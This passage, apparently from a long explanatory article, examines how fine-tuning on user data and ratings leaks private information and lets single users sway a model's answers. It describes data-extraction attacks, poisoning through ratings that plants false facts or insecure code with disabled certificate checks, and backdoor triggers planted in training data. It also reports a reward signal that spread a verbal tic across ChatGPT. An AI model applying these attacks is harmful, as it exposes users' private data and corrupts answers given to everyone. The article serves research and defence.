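A product with millions of users is thus closer to the Reddit case, where the attack barely beat guessing. But the average can understate the risk to some users. When the researchers added a shared ten-token phrase to every comment from some artificial Reddit users, the AUC for those users rose from 56% to 65%. A fixed email signature would have a similar effect. Increasing the model to 1.3 billion parameters made almost no difference on the news data.

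Limiting the size of each training update, a common remedy, had no effect on the attack. Stopping training early, another common remedy, would help little, because on the news data the attack reached 95% of its final strength after only 5% of the fine-tuning. Cutting each artificial user's data from 100 documents to five brought the attack's success close to chance, but a developer can do that only when there are plenty of users to learn from.

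The study is three years old, and its models are tiny by current standards. The attack also needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which a chat window that returns only words does not supply. Even a successful attack may reveal little, since Ruth's use of a popular assistant is hardly a secret. The attack would be much more serious if the developer had fine-tuned the model only on data from people with a particular illness, because showing that Ruth's data was in the training set would then disclose her diagnosis.

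### What ratings leave behind

How much the model retains of a conversation that Ruth rated depends on which part of preference tuning uses it. Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) studied this at Google in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, using 6,554 Python programs that another model wrote for the purpose. They counted a program as memorized if the trained model, given the beginning, reproduced the rest with at most a 10% difference, and a control model trained without these programs did not.

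After direct fine-tuning, the model memorized 17.6% of the programs in the larger part of the set. When the researchers used the same programs to train only the reward model in RLHF, the final language model memorized 0.9%. With Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a method related to DPO that learns directly from preferences, Google's open models Gemma 2B and 7B memorized 18.2% and 19.5%.

In RLHF, only the reward model trains on the rated answers. The language model gets a score for each answer it writes itself, and that score can convey very little of somebody else's text. IPO's loss depends directly on the probability the language model assigns to the rated answers. DPO and KTO also train on that text, so they probably carry a similar risk, though Pappu and colleagues tested only IPO.

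The comparison has some weaknesses. The RLHF result came from Gemini Nano-1, a small Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, while the IPO results came from Gemma. The gap between RLHF and IPO also nearly disappeared in the part of the experiment that most resembles personal data. When file paths contained invented people's names, models reproduced 50% of them after direct fine-tuning, 0% after RLHF and 0.6% after IPO. So the study supports using a reward model when whole answers are sensitive, but it gives less reason to think IPO will expose a name inside an answer.

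RLHF doesn't remove everything the model memorized earlier, either. Of 319 programs memorized during ordinary fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorized after reinforcement learning. The paper's abstract says most such examples survive, which slightly overstates these figures. The penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point can also preserve what it has already memorized. For the file paths, the memorization rate stayed at 54.8% with a strong penalty and fell to 12.6% with a weak one.

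*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) reports that after just 100 steps of DPO on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, a membership attack on the preference data had an AUC of 0.80. Adding synthetic examples that favoured withholding a private identifier over revealing it lowered the AUC to about 0.6. The drop was uneven across types of data, and each test used at most 100 training examples. In a smaller model, adding more of these privacy examples also reduced accuracy on held-out judgements about harmlessness from 46% to 43%. The method takes few resources, but it is difficult to say whose data it would protect.

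### Getting alignment data back out

Developers use *alignment data*, which can include material from users, to teach a model to follow instructions, reason and behave well. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows a simple way to recover some of it. Chat models mark the start of a user's turn with special tokens that appear only in the later stages of training. The researchers prompted OLMo 2 13B, an open model with public training data, with only these tokens. It generated user questions and answers, many of them very close to training examples.

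Barbero and colleagues argue that the standard test, which compares texts character by character, undercounts memorization by at least a factor of ten. One maths question a model generated matched a training question except for the wrong options in a multiple-choice list. The character comparison gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual cut-off of 0.9. A comparison of meaning, based on numerical representations of the two texts, gave 0.99.

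Similarity of meaning is the right test for a company that wants to protect its training exercises, but only sometimes for personal data. A paraphrase of Ruth's remark about her epilepsy would still disclose her condition, and a character comparison would probably miss the paraphrase. A phone number with two wrong digits, however, discloses very little, even if the sentence is otherwise similar. The factor of ten therefore shouldn't be applied to names and numbers.

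More surprisingly, Open-Reasoner-Zero, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on maths problems with reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions exactly. Training made some questions about a million times more probable, from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, although reinforcement learning rewards the answer and there is no obvious reason for the question to become more likely. Barbero and colleagues could not explain the mechanism. Pappu and colleagues had found that fewer than 0.5% of prompts were memorized in their own reinforcement learning runs. The results are compatible, because Pappu and colleagues measured a rate for a fixed set of prompts, while Barbero and colleagues showed that some questions turn up among 100,000 samples. Even if reinforcement learning passes little information about answers into the weights, prompts may still end up there, and Ruth's private details are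 more likely to be in her prompts than in the answers.

All of this concerns open models, where the attacker controls the opening markers. A closed service adds these markers itself. Barbero and colleagues think an attacker might be able to imitate the markers, but they did not try it.

### Hospital records and the price of protection

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained open models to write follow-up plans, using 26,306 real discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. Patients' names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name, sometimes with the name's first letter, and checked whether it supplied the rest.

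Given the first letter of a name, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times afterwards. The first 25 must have been guesses, unless the hospital's private records had somehow reached the model's original training data. The 91 correct answers covered only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning. In the largest models tested, with eight and 12 billion parameters, fine-tuning reduced the count of correct answers. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the model produced it. In real documents, the surrounding text seems to matter at least as much as repetition, which fits the OpenAI results on prompts.

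Szep and colleagues also compared four defences:

- *Differential privacy* adds noise during training to limit the effect of any one example.
- *Unlearning* trains the finished model to make selected names less probable.
- *Regularization* applies a similar penalty during fine-tuning.
- *DPO* teaches the finished model to prefer a version of the text with the names masked.

The table gives the results for the one-billion-parameter model on the discharge summaries and on a synthetic set of financial documents. The task scores are accuracy for the financial documents and similarity to the real follow-up plan for the summaries. The numbers in brackets are counts of distinct names.

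| Training | Financial task | Names recovered | Summary task | Names recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 12.1% | 3,402 (1,758) | 0.52 | 25 (15) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 87.2% | 3,601 (1,720) | 0.71 | 91 (15) |
| Differential privacy | 74.8% | 3,563 (1,767) | 0.70 | 30 (11) |
| Unlearning | 76.2% | 2,717 (1,323) | 0.67 | 31 (13) |
| Regularization | 81.1% | 3,297 (1,534) | 0.68 | 6,841 (142) |
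| DPO | 79.2% | 2,616 (1,167) | 0.71 | 31 (13) |

Differential privacy lowered accuracy by 12 points on the financial documents and prevented almost no leakage, but it worked well on the summaries with a small loss in performance. Regularization made leakage much worse on the summaries, where the model began producing names constantly. DPO looks like the best compromise here. On the eight-billion-parameter model, it cut the count from 48 to three while the task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. However, DPO may only suppress names in the model's output while leaving them in the weights, where a different attack might still find them.

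Results also vary a lot between single runs. Averaged over several runs, ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries gave 46 correct names and differential privacy gave 27, about 40% fewer. Szep and colleagues report that this was roughly the largest reduction in direct memorization that any of their methods achieved in the repeated runs.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a defence that works more selectively. They split the training data in half and train a reference model on one half. While training the target model on the other half, they add a penalty to the loss for each token:

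loss = −log p + w · max(0, log p − log p_ref − ε)

Here p is the target model's probability for the token, p_ref is the reference model's, w sets the strength of the penalty and ε is a tolerance. The bracket contains the same log-ratio that a user inference attack uses. If a pattern appears in both halves, both models learn it, the ratio stays near zero and training proceeds as usual. If it appears only in the target's half, the ratio rises above ε and the penalty applies, without anyone having to label the sensitive parts in advance. At w = 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary training pressure to make that token more probable.

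In the experiment with twenty favourite numbers, this method brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model and raised the held-out loss by only a few thousandths. Differential privacy strong enough to do the same multiplied that loss several times over. The method also did better than the alternatives on student essays and medical cases, in models of up to eight billion parameters. Its main drawback is that the finished model learns from only half of the developer's data. The developer also has to train the reference model and run it alongside the target. Unlike differential privacy, the method offers no mathematical guarantee, and nobody has yet tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

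For a consumer assistant, the developer would also have to divide the data by user. If Ruth mentioned her epilepsy in two chats and those chats landed in different halves of the data, both models could learn it. The ratio would stay low, and the penalty would treat her diagnosis as common knowledge.

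## How one user's ratings can change what everyone is told

A company that trains on ratings from millions of users may hope that no single user matters much. Ruth's dislike of padding should average out, and so should any attempt by her timber merchant to get his firm recommended. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) lists this dilution among the reasons developers have seen user feedback as low-risk training data. How well dilution works depends partly on what the developer counts.

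### People and ratings

Suppose 500 customers each compare two answers about where to buy oak, and all of them prefer the one that lists several suppliers. The merchant makes the same comparison 1,000 times and always picks the answer that names only his firm. If the developer counts each person once, the merchant has one vote in 501, but if every rating counts equally, he has 1,000 votes out of 1,500 and his preference wins.

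Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that when RLHF pools everyone's choices without identifying who made them, the finished model has the same average effect as a system that answers each question by picking a rater at random and following that rater's choice. The chance of picking a given rater equals that person's share of the ratings on the question. The proof assumes that everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same fixed features of an answer, and that training covers the same mix of questions as real use. Commercial assistants meet these conditions only roughly, but the result is still a fair guide.

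The merchant's influence on an answer depends on his share of the ratings on that question, so he doesn't have to outnumber the millions of people who rate answers on other subjects. If other people supply only 200 ratings on timber suppliers in his county, his own 800 make up 80% of the total. Ruth could have similar influence without meaning to if hardly anyone else rates answers about bandsaw blades.

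Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooling gives nobody a reason to lie, provided that raters always choose the answer they prefer. However, the result takes each person's weight as given, and a thumbs button lets people increase their own weight by rating more often. If people's choices are noisy, dishonest rating can be a problem even when everyone gives the same number of ratings. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that every rater makes the same number of comparisons. They prove that a single dishonest rater can still, in the worst case, make the result of one published RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone.

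### An invented animal

Hillel and colleagues, a team from MIT and IBM, tested how ratings alone can change a model. They published the study in 2025 and presented a later version at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their main model was Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model from 2023 with seven billion parameters. They tried to make it treat the wag, an animal they had invented, as real by tuning it with KTO on 2,000 rated answers. A public dataset that stood in for ordinary users' feedback supplied 1,800 of the answers, and the other 200 were about the wag.

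The attacker has no more access than Ruth. He can write prompts and rate answers, but he can approve the false claim only after the model has produced it. In a separate check, the team's prompts got GPT-5 to produce the planted text in 43% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%. Using a stronger model apparently doesn't prevent this step, though the team did not go on to train GPT-5. For the training itself, they used a script to simulate a log of conversations and ratings.

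They then made the model choose between two statements, one falsely describing the wag as an animal and one denying that it exists. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the rated conversations were closer to the test question. When the team wrote false question-and-answer pairs straight into the training data, which no ordinary user could do, the model chose the false statement 97% of the time.

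A model that guesses between two options will be wrong half the time, so the 51% may mean only that the model had stopped rejecting the wag, not that it was treating the wag as real. The 65% is harder to explain as guessing, but it is well below 97%.

The model still scored about 60% on TinyMMLU, a short benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 63.2% before training. A developer who checked only general ability would probably have released it. The training data didn't identify users, so 200 ratings from one account would have had the same effect as one rating each from 200 accounts. The two would differ only if the developer limited each user's contribution.

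### False news among ordinary ratings

The team repeated the test with plausible but false financial headlines, such as one reporting a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index, and varied the amount of ordinary feedback.

| Planted examples | Ordinary examples | Planted share | False headline chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 34% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 73% |
| 200 | 1,800 | 10% | 80.7% |

Cutting the planted share to a tenth of its size lowered the attack's success by less than eight points, and some of that drop came from halving the number of planted examples. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of planted examples. General ability again held steady, with the TinyMMLU score rising by about 2%.

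The starting rate of 34% is high because small models tend to make things up when asked a vague question about markets. The team argues that this makes the result conservative, since the attack had to work despite a noisy baseline. The high rate could also mean that the model's answers were not firmly set and so were easy to change.

### From one question to another

It may seem odd that approving an answer in one contrived conversation affects a plain question that somebody else asks later. The reason lies in the training objective. For a single rating, the KTO loss is

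loss = 1 − σ(f · β · [log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x)) − z])

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and f is +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The model in training assigns the answer a probability of p, and the original model assigns it p_ref. β sets the strength of the effect, and z is a reference level. After an approval, training lowers the loss by making y more probable after x. The formula has no term for why the user approved, so f is +1 both when someone enjoys a line of fiction and when someone vouches for a fact.

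Training makes y more probable by changing weights that the model also uses for every other prompt. For a small training step of size η, the effect on the same answer after a different prompt x′ is roughly

change in log p(y | x′) ≈ η · c · [∇log p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x′)]

Each ∇ is a list of how strongly each weight affects that log-probability. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. c is positive when the user approved the answer. If both prompts ask what a wag is, the model uses many of the same weights in the same way, so the dot product is positive and approval in one conversation makes the answer more likely in the other. If the second prompt is about soup, the dot product is close to zero.

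Developers rely on this effect, since a user who praises a clear explanation of tides would presumably like a clear explanation of eclipses too. The effect also helps explain why the attack worked better when the rated conversations resembled the test question, and why ordinary feedback did so little to stop it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the planted examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and cancel little of that push. Only ratings on the same subject would oppose it directly, and no other users were rating answers about wags.

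### Choosing an answer and writing one

Users rarely ask an assistant to pick between two statements, so a more realistic test is to ask the model what a wag is and let it write the reply. The attack mostly failed this test. Even with 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers about the wag and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 planted examples out of 10,000, it gave the planted claim in 16% of its answers. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* reports 11% for the invented wag and 8% for the news, both at large data volumes. When the team wrote the training examples directly, the model repeated the falsehood in 93% of its free answers. A model can therefore learn to repeat a planted fact in free answers, but ratings are a poor way to teach it.

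Computer code was the exception. The team rewarded code that switches off the check on a website's security certificate, which lets an attacker intercept the connection. When 200 of the 2,000 examples were planted, the tuned model wrote the insecure version in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that promoting something the model already does is easier than overwriting learned facts. The merchant's plan is more like the code than the wag, because a model that already names his firm now and then only has to do so more often, without learning a new fact.

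The choice of training method also seems to matter. With DPO instead of KTO, the team reports 11% for multiple choice and 5% for free answers. They call these results comparable to KTO's, which is hard to reconcile with KTO's 51% and 65%. The DPO results do show that the attack isn't limited to one method.

*LLM Hypnosis* seems to have had no direct replication, but *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) includes a related DPO experiment. One in ten preference pairs trained the model to be negative about AI whenever the subject came up. The tuned models learned to rank the planted answers higher, but their own written answers changed only partly in that direction. This may be because DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between the two answers, which it can do by making the rejected one less likely.

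Suppose the planted answer has a probability of 0.1% and the honest one 50%. Training can make the planted answer more likely relative to the honest one by cutting the honest answer to 5% and leaving the planted answer at 0.1%. This would count as progress for the attacker on a multiple-choice test, but users would almost never see the planted answer.

### A fixed number or a fixed share

The smallest share of planted ratings in the table is 1%. For a product trained on ten million ratings, the merchant would have to supply 100,000 if the attack always needed 1%, but he could finish in a weekend if it needed only 100 regardless of the total.

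The best evidence that an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned examples comes from a different kind of attack. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, planting documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

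The pattern also held in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on ratings. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present. The number of planted examples they needed barely changed when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

These attackers wrote the planted text and tied it to a phrase that ordinary text doesn't contain, so no clean example taught the model to respond differently to that phrase. A false claim about a famous company has to outweigh everything else in the training data about that company. The merchant's case falls in between, since other people ask about timber, but not often. The attacks by Souly and colleagues weakened slowly when training continued on clean data, and the team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later stages that turn a raw model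 into an assistant.

Ordinary data can sometimes even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them still answered in English. When they added 100,000 similar lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael, but never for other names.

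They explain that the planted lists alone don't show whether the trait belongs to the task or to the name, while the clean lists do. The effect still required a minimum number of planted examples. In a related experiment, one model adopted a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael after training on 600 planted examples, but in only 7.7% when a training set of the same size contained 100. Adding unrelated instructions weakened the effect. Clarke and colleagues trained on example answers, so the result may not carry over to ratings. If it does, a developer who tested a suspicious batch of feedback on its own could find it harmless, then create the problem by mixing it with everyone else's.

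Dilution works better against someone who wants to make the model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of overall quality grows roughly as a power of the share of corrupted text. Adding clean data lowers that share and therefore the damage. Ordinary quality tests would also reveal damage on this scale, but not a preference for one timber merchant.

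### In a commercial product

Several features of a commercial product could make the attack harder. A current assistant is much larger than Zephyr, and its knowledge is probably harder to override, although Souly and colleagues found that larger models were no better protected in the range of sizes they tested. A developer may also use ratings only to train a reward model, in which case a false claim about wags could spread only if the model produced it unprompted during training and received a high score for it. This is unlikely for a claim about an invented animal, but quite likely for one about a merchant the model already mentions.

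Ordinary users' feedback may do less to offset a patient attacker's ratings than its volume suggests, since the attacker's ratings would be far more consistent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for training signals in people's responses to answers in two collections of real chat logs. Using the content of that feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

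Operators can look for suspicious patterns in the ratings. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) considers an AI travel agent that learns from feedback which flight providers people prefer. The paper recommends tracking how fast ratings arrive and watching for sudden shifts, such as a 400% increase in five-star ratings for one tool from a single region. This should catch a merchant who rates 1,000 answers from his office over a weekend, but it might miss one who spreads them over a year.

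Another approach is to decide whose ratings to trust. The method in *Users as Annotators* (2025) shows people answers from a stronger and a weaker model, tracks their choices, and trains only on ratings from those who seem to be paying attention. Because it is meant to screen out careless users, the merchant could pass by rating honestly on every subject except timber.

Filtering out raters also changes the result when nobody is cheating. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority judgement on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters had judged content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale.

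Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each person's preferences separately and taking the median. Suppose four people's estimated preferences for the merchant's firm are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the merchant's is 50. The average is about 10, but the median is 0.1, however far the merchant exaggerates. With k raters, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit in the worst case. The median method avoids this limit by making extra assumptions and accepting a small remaining incentive to lie. It treats each account as a separate person, so the merchant could still control the median by opening enough accounts.

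There seems to be no publicly known case in which one user's ratings changed what a deployed assistant told everyone else. The closest cases involve web pages that AI systems looked up while answering, which requires no change to their shared weights. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of the Ballot Brief, an AI-built election site controlled by one man. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the US election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reports that groups that plant false stories online once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies.

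The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Developers hold the rating logs, so a stranger who noticed Ruth's merchant at the top of every list could not find out whether ratings had put him there.

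## Why a preference rewarded for some users spreads to others

Preferences spread to other users even when nobody is trying to spread them. Training data often doesn't record whose preference a rating expresses, so the model learns it as everyone's. Labelling whose preference it is doesn't confine it to those users either, because training on labelled examples still changes weights that the model uses for all its answers.

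### From 60% of the votes to 98% of the answers

Suppose users compare a blunt answer, A, with a padded one, B. 60% of them prefer A and 40% prefer B, and the developer doesn't record who chose which. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model fits these votes exactly when

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5 ≈ 0.41

RLHF then trains the language model to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If β is the weight of the penalty, the best the model can do is

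p(A)/p(B) = [p_ref(A)/p_ref(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)]/β)

where p_ref is the probability before training. If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, the ratio is 1.5 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 57.7. The model therefore gives answer A about 98% of the time, and the answer that 40% of users wanted almost disappears.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the general rule, which applies to both RLHF and DPO. The best policy raises each answer's share of the votes to the power 1/β. Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. With β at 0.1 and an even start, the rule gives these results:

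| Users who prefer A | Answers that are A |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 99.9999% |

The second row matters most for one person's influence. If 1,000 people are evenly divided and ten switch to A, A's share of the answers would rise from 50% to 60%. A few users can therefore have influence far out of proportion to their number, but only when everyone else is almost evenly split.

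Under Wojtowicz and colleagues' random-rater rule, the model would give A only 60% of the time in the original example. Their result, under its assumptions, concerns the model's average effect rather than how often the model gives a particular answer.

A real training run may also not reach the 98% end point, and the even start is a simplification. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so two complete answers rarely start out about equally likely. If the starting model gave B 99% of the time, the same votes would raise A only to about 37%, and the minority's answer would still be the usual one. If it gave A 99% of the time, B would almost disappear. The paper calls the extreme case "preference collapse". An even start is more realistic for a broad choice,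 such as whether to be blunt, than for a choice between two exact wordings.

Exaggerating the majority's preference is sometimes useful. In a public dataset that Slocum and colleagues used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement is thought to be random error. A developer would want training to overrule such errors, but the votes look the same when 40% of people have different tastes from the majority.

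Slocum and colleagues propose a fix called Soft Preference Learning. The usual penalty keeps the model close to its starting point and its answers varied, and their method weights these two effects separately. If the starting model gave A and B equally often, setting the variety weight to 1 would make it give A 60% of the time and B 40%. In practice, quality began to fall as they moved the weight towards 1, and an intermediate value worked best.

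Picking answers at random in proportion to the votes helps if the aim is to show the range of opinion, but it does little for Ruth. A user gets the answer they prefer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%, compared with 60% if the model always gives A. To do better than 60%, the model needs information about who is asking.

### What the votes leave out

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The rater's identity is the obvious example. Others are the rater's mood, the day of the week, and whether the rater was told to judge helpfulness or safety.

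The main example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. The developer asks customers whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most of the customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This slightly improves the answers for most students but badly harms the few who needed to know about the grant.

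The two measures can differ widely. Suppose 80% of the students lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20. By the rule above, the trained model would leave it out 99.9999% of the time. Collecting more votes wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, because a click doesn't record how much the choice mattered.

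They also proved that a pooled reward model ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The majority's favourite can therefore lose. For example, suppose 60% of users, including Ruth, like a one-line answer best, then a short explanation, then an essay. The other 40% like the short explanation best, then the essay, then the one-line answer. The short explanation gets the highest score, even though most users prefer the one-line answer.

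- The one-liner beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average is 60%.
- The short explanation beats the one-liner 40% of the time and the essay 100% of the time, so its average is 70%.
- The essay beats the one-liner 40% of the time and never beats the short explanation, so its average is 20%.

The short explanation ranks first, even though 60% of users would rather have the one-liner. The one-liner would have won if the developer had left the essay out of the comparisons. So the answer everyone gets can depend on which alternatives voters were shown, as well as on who voted.

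Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people disagree for some unrecorded reason. The researchers tested this on a dataset that mixed judgements of helpfulness with judgements of harmlessness. The answers' visible content explained 89% of the variation in scores in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. So the method detected the mixture even though it wasn't labelled. Applied to Ruth's thumbs-downs, the method could show a developer that people disagree about padding, but not that Ruth is one of those who hate it.

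### A code for each user

The direct remedy is to put the label back. Personalized RLHF, or P-RLHF, is the method that Li, Lipton and Leqi propose in the paper that showed how standard preference tuning assumes one set of tastes. It gives each user a small code made of numbers, which training adjusts along with the language model. In the simplest version, the code for user i is

eᵢ = e₀ + oᵢ

where e₀ is common to everyone and oᵢ is that user's own offset. The system puts the code in front of the prompt, in the same numerical form as the words. For large numbers of users, a second version builds each person's code by blending a few shared ones, which needs far less storage.

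Training uses every rating twice, once with the user's code and once with only e₀. New users have no offset yet, so the model learns how to answer them from the second use, which pools everyone's ratings.

To test the method, Li and colleagues took summaries of Reddit posts that ten workers had compared, and replaced the workers' real choices with simulated ones. Seven workers were simulated as always preferring the longer summary, and three as always preferring the shorter. The model wrote long summaries for the seven and empty ones for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. The researchers count the empty summaries as correct because they are the shortest possible. The result shows that the codes kept the two groups apart, but a real person who likes short summaries would not want an empty one.

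New users got summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO, which were longer than the original model's. The majority's preference therefore still reached new users through e₀. Li and colleagues regard this as the ideal result when nothing is known about a user, and it is hard to see what else the model could do without asking. However, P-RLHF protects Ruth from other people's preferences better than it protects new users, who can be affected by hers.

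The team also used PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries. With GPT-4o playing each user, the personalized versions matched or beat ordinary DPO in 62% to 66% of cases. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because the comparison used only 76 samples from 20 people and counted a tie as a win for both sides. In a later check with 70 people, using only the learned codes and no written descriptions of the users, the figure was 65%.

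P-RLHF trains the language model and the user codes together. A user's code can indicate when the model should be blunt, but training the model to be blunt still changes weights that all users share.

### Why a label doesn't contain the change

A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Let p be the probability that an answer contains some habit, such as a joke about goblins. Let c be 1 when the user has chosen a certain personality and 0 otherwise. Then let

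log[p/(1 − p)] = b + wc

The left-hand side is called the *logit*. The parameter b affects every conversation, while w matters only when the personality is on.

Suppose we now train the model to produce the habit, using only conversations where c = 1. In these conversations, raising b or w by a small amount raises the logit by the same amount, so each training step adds equally to both. If each has grown by δ by the end, the logit has risen by 2δ where c = 1. Where c = 0, w has no effect, so the logit has risen by δ. Half of the change has spread to people who never chose the personality, although none of their conversations were in the training data.

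For example, suppose the habit starts at 1% everywhere and training raises it to 20% with the personality on. The logit rises by 3.21, from −4.60 to −1.39. For everyone else, it rises by 1.60, which takes the habit to 4.8%. That is a much smaller increase in percentage points, but these users would still see the joke almost five times as often as before.

The share that spreads is one half when the label has the same strength as everything else. If the model represents the label with strength k, so that the logit is b + wkc, the share is 1/(1 + k²). That is 10% at k = 3 and 92% at k = 0.3, where the model represents the label only weakly.

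The same effect carried the planted facts in *LLM Hypnosis* from one question to another. The two-parameter model also suggests a fix, but it works only for habits that somebody has noticed. If training includes ordinary conversations where c = 0 and discourages the habit there, b goes back down and the habit has to come from w.

### OpenAI's goblins

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a very similar case in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look especially alarming at the time.

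GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures much more often. This time OpenAI found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy", one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The other third appeared in responses to people who were not using Nerdy.

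The Nerdy prompt told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world, which explains some of this. To explain the rest, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward signal stood out, the one OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality. It scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

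OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. It then tracked the two words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it.

It may seem odd that the habit could spread so evenly and still be so concentrated in Nerdy. But equal relative growth preserves whatever gap was there at the start. Suppose that goblins appeared in 4% of Nerdy answers and 0.05% of other answers before training, and in 12% and 0.15% afterwards. Both rates have tripled, and Nerdy answers still contain goblins 80 times as often. (These rates are invented, since OpenAI published only the relative figures.)

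The spread was also more complete than the two-parameter model predicts for a full-strength label. In that model, when the rate with the prompt triples, the rate without it less than doubles. The two rates actually grew nearly equally, so almost all of the change went into b, as if training had barely linked the creatures to the Nerdy prompt.

The habit also passed from one model to the next through fine-tuning data. OpenAI reuses some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as examples for later fine-tuning. The reward had made creatures more common in those answers, so they also became more common in the examples, and a model trained on the examples was more likely to mention them. By this stage, the text was no longer connected to the Nerdy reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres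 and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins became much rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex.

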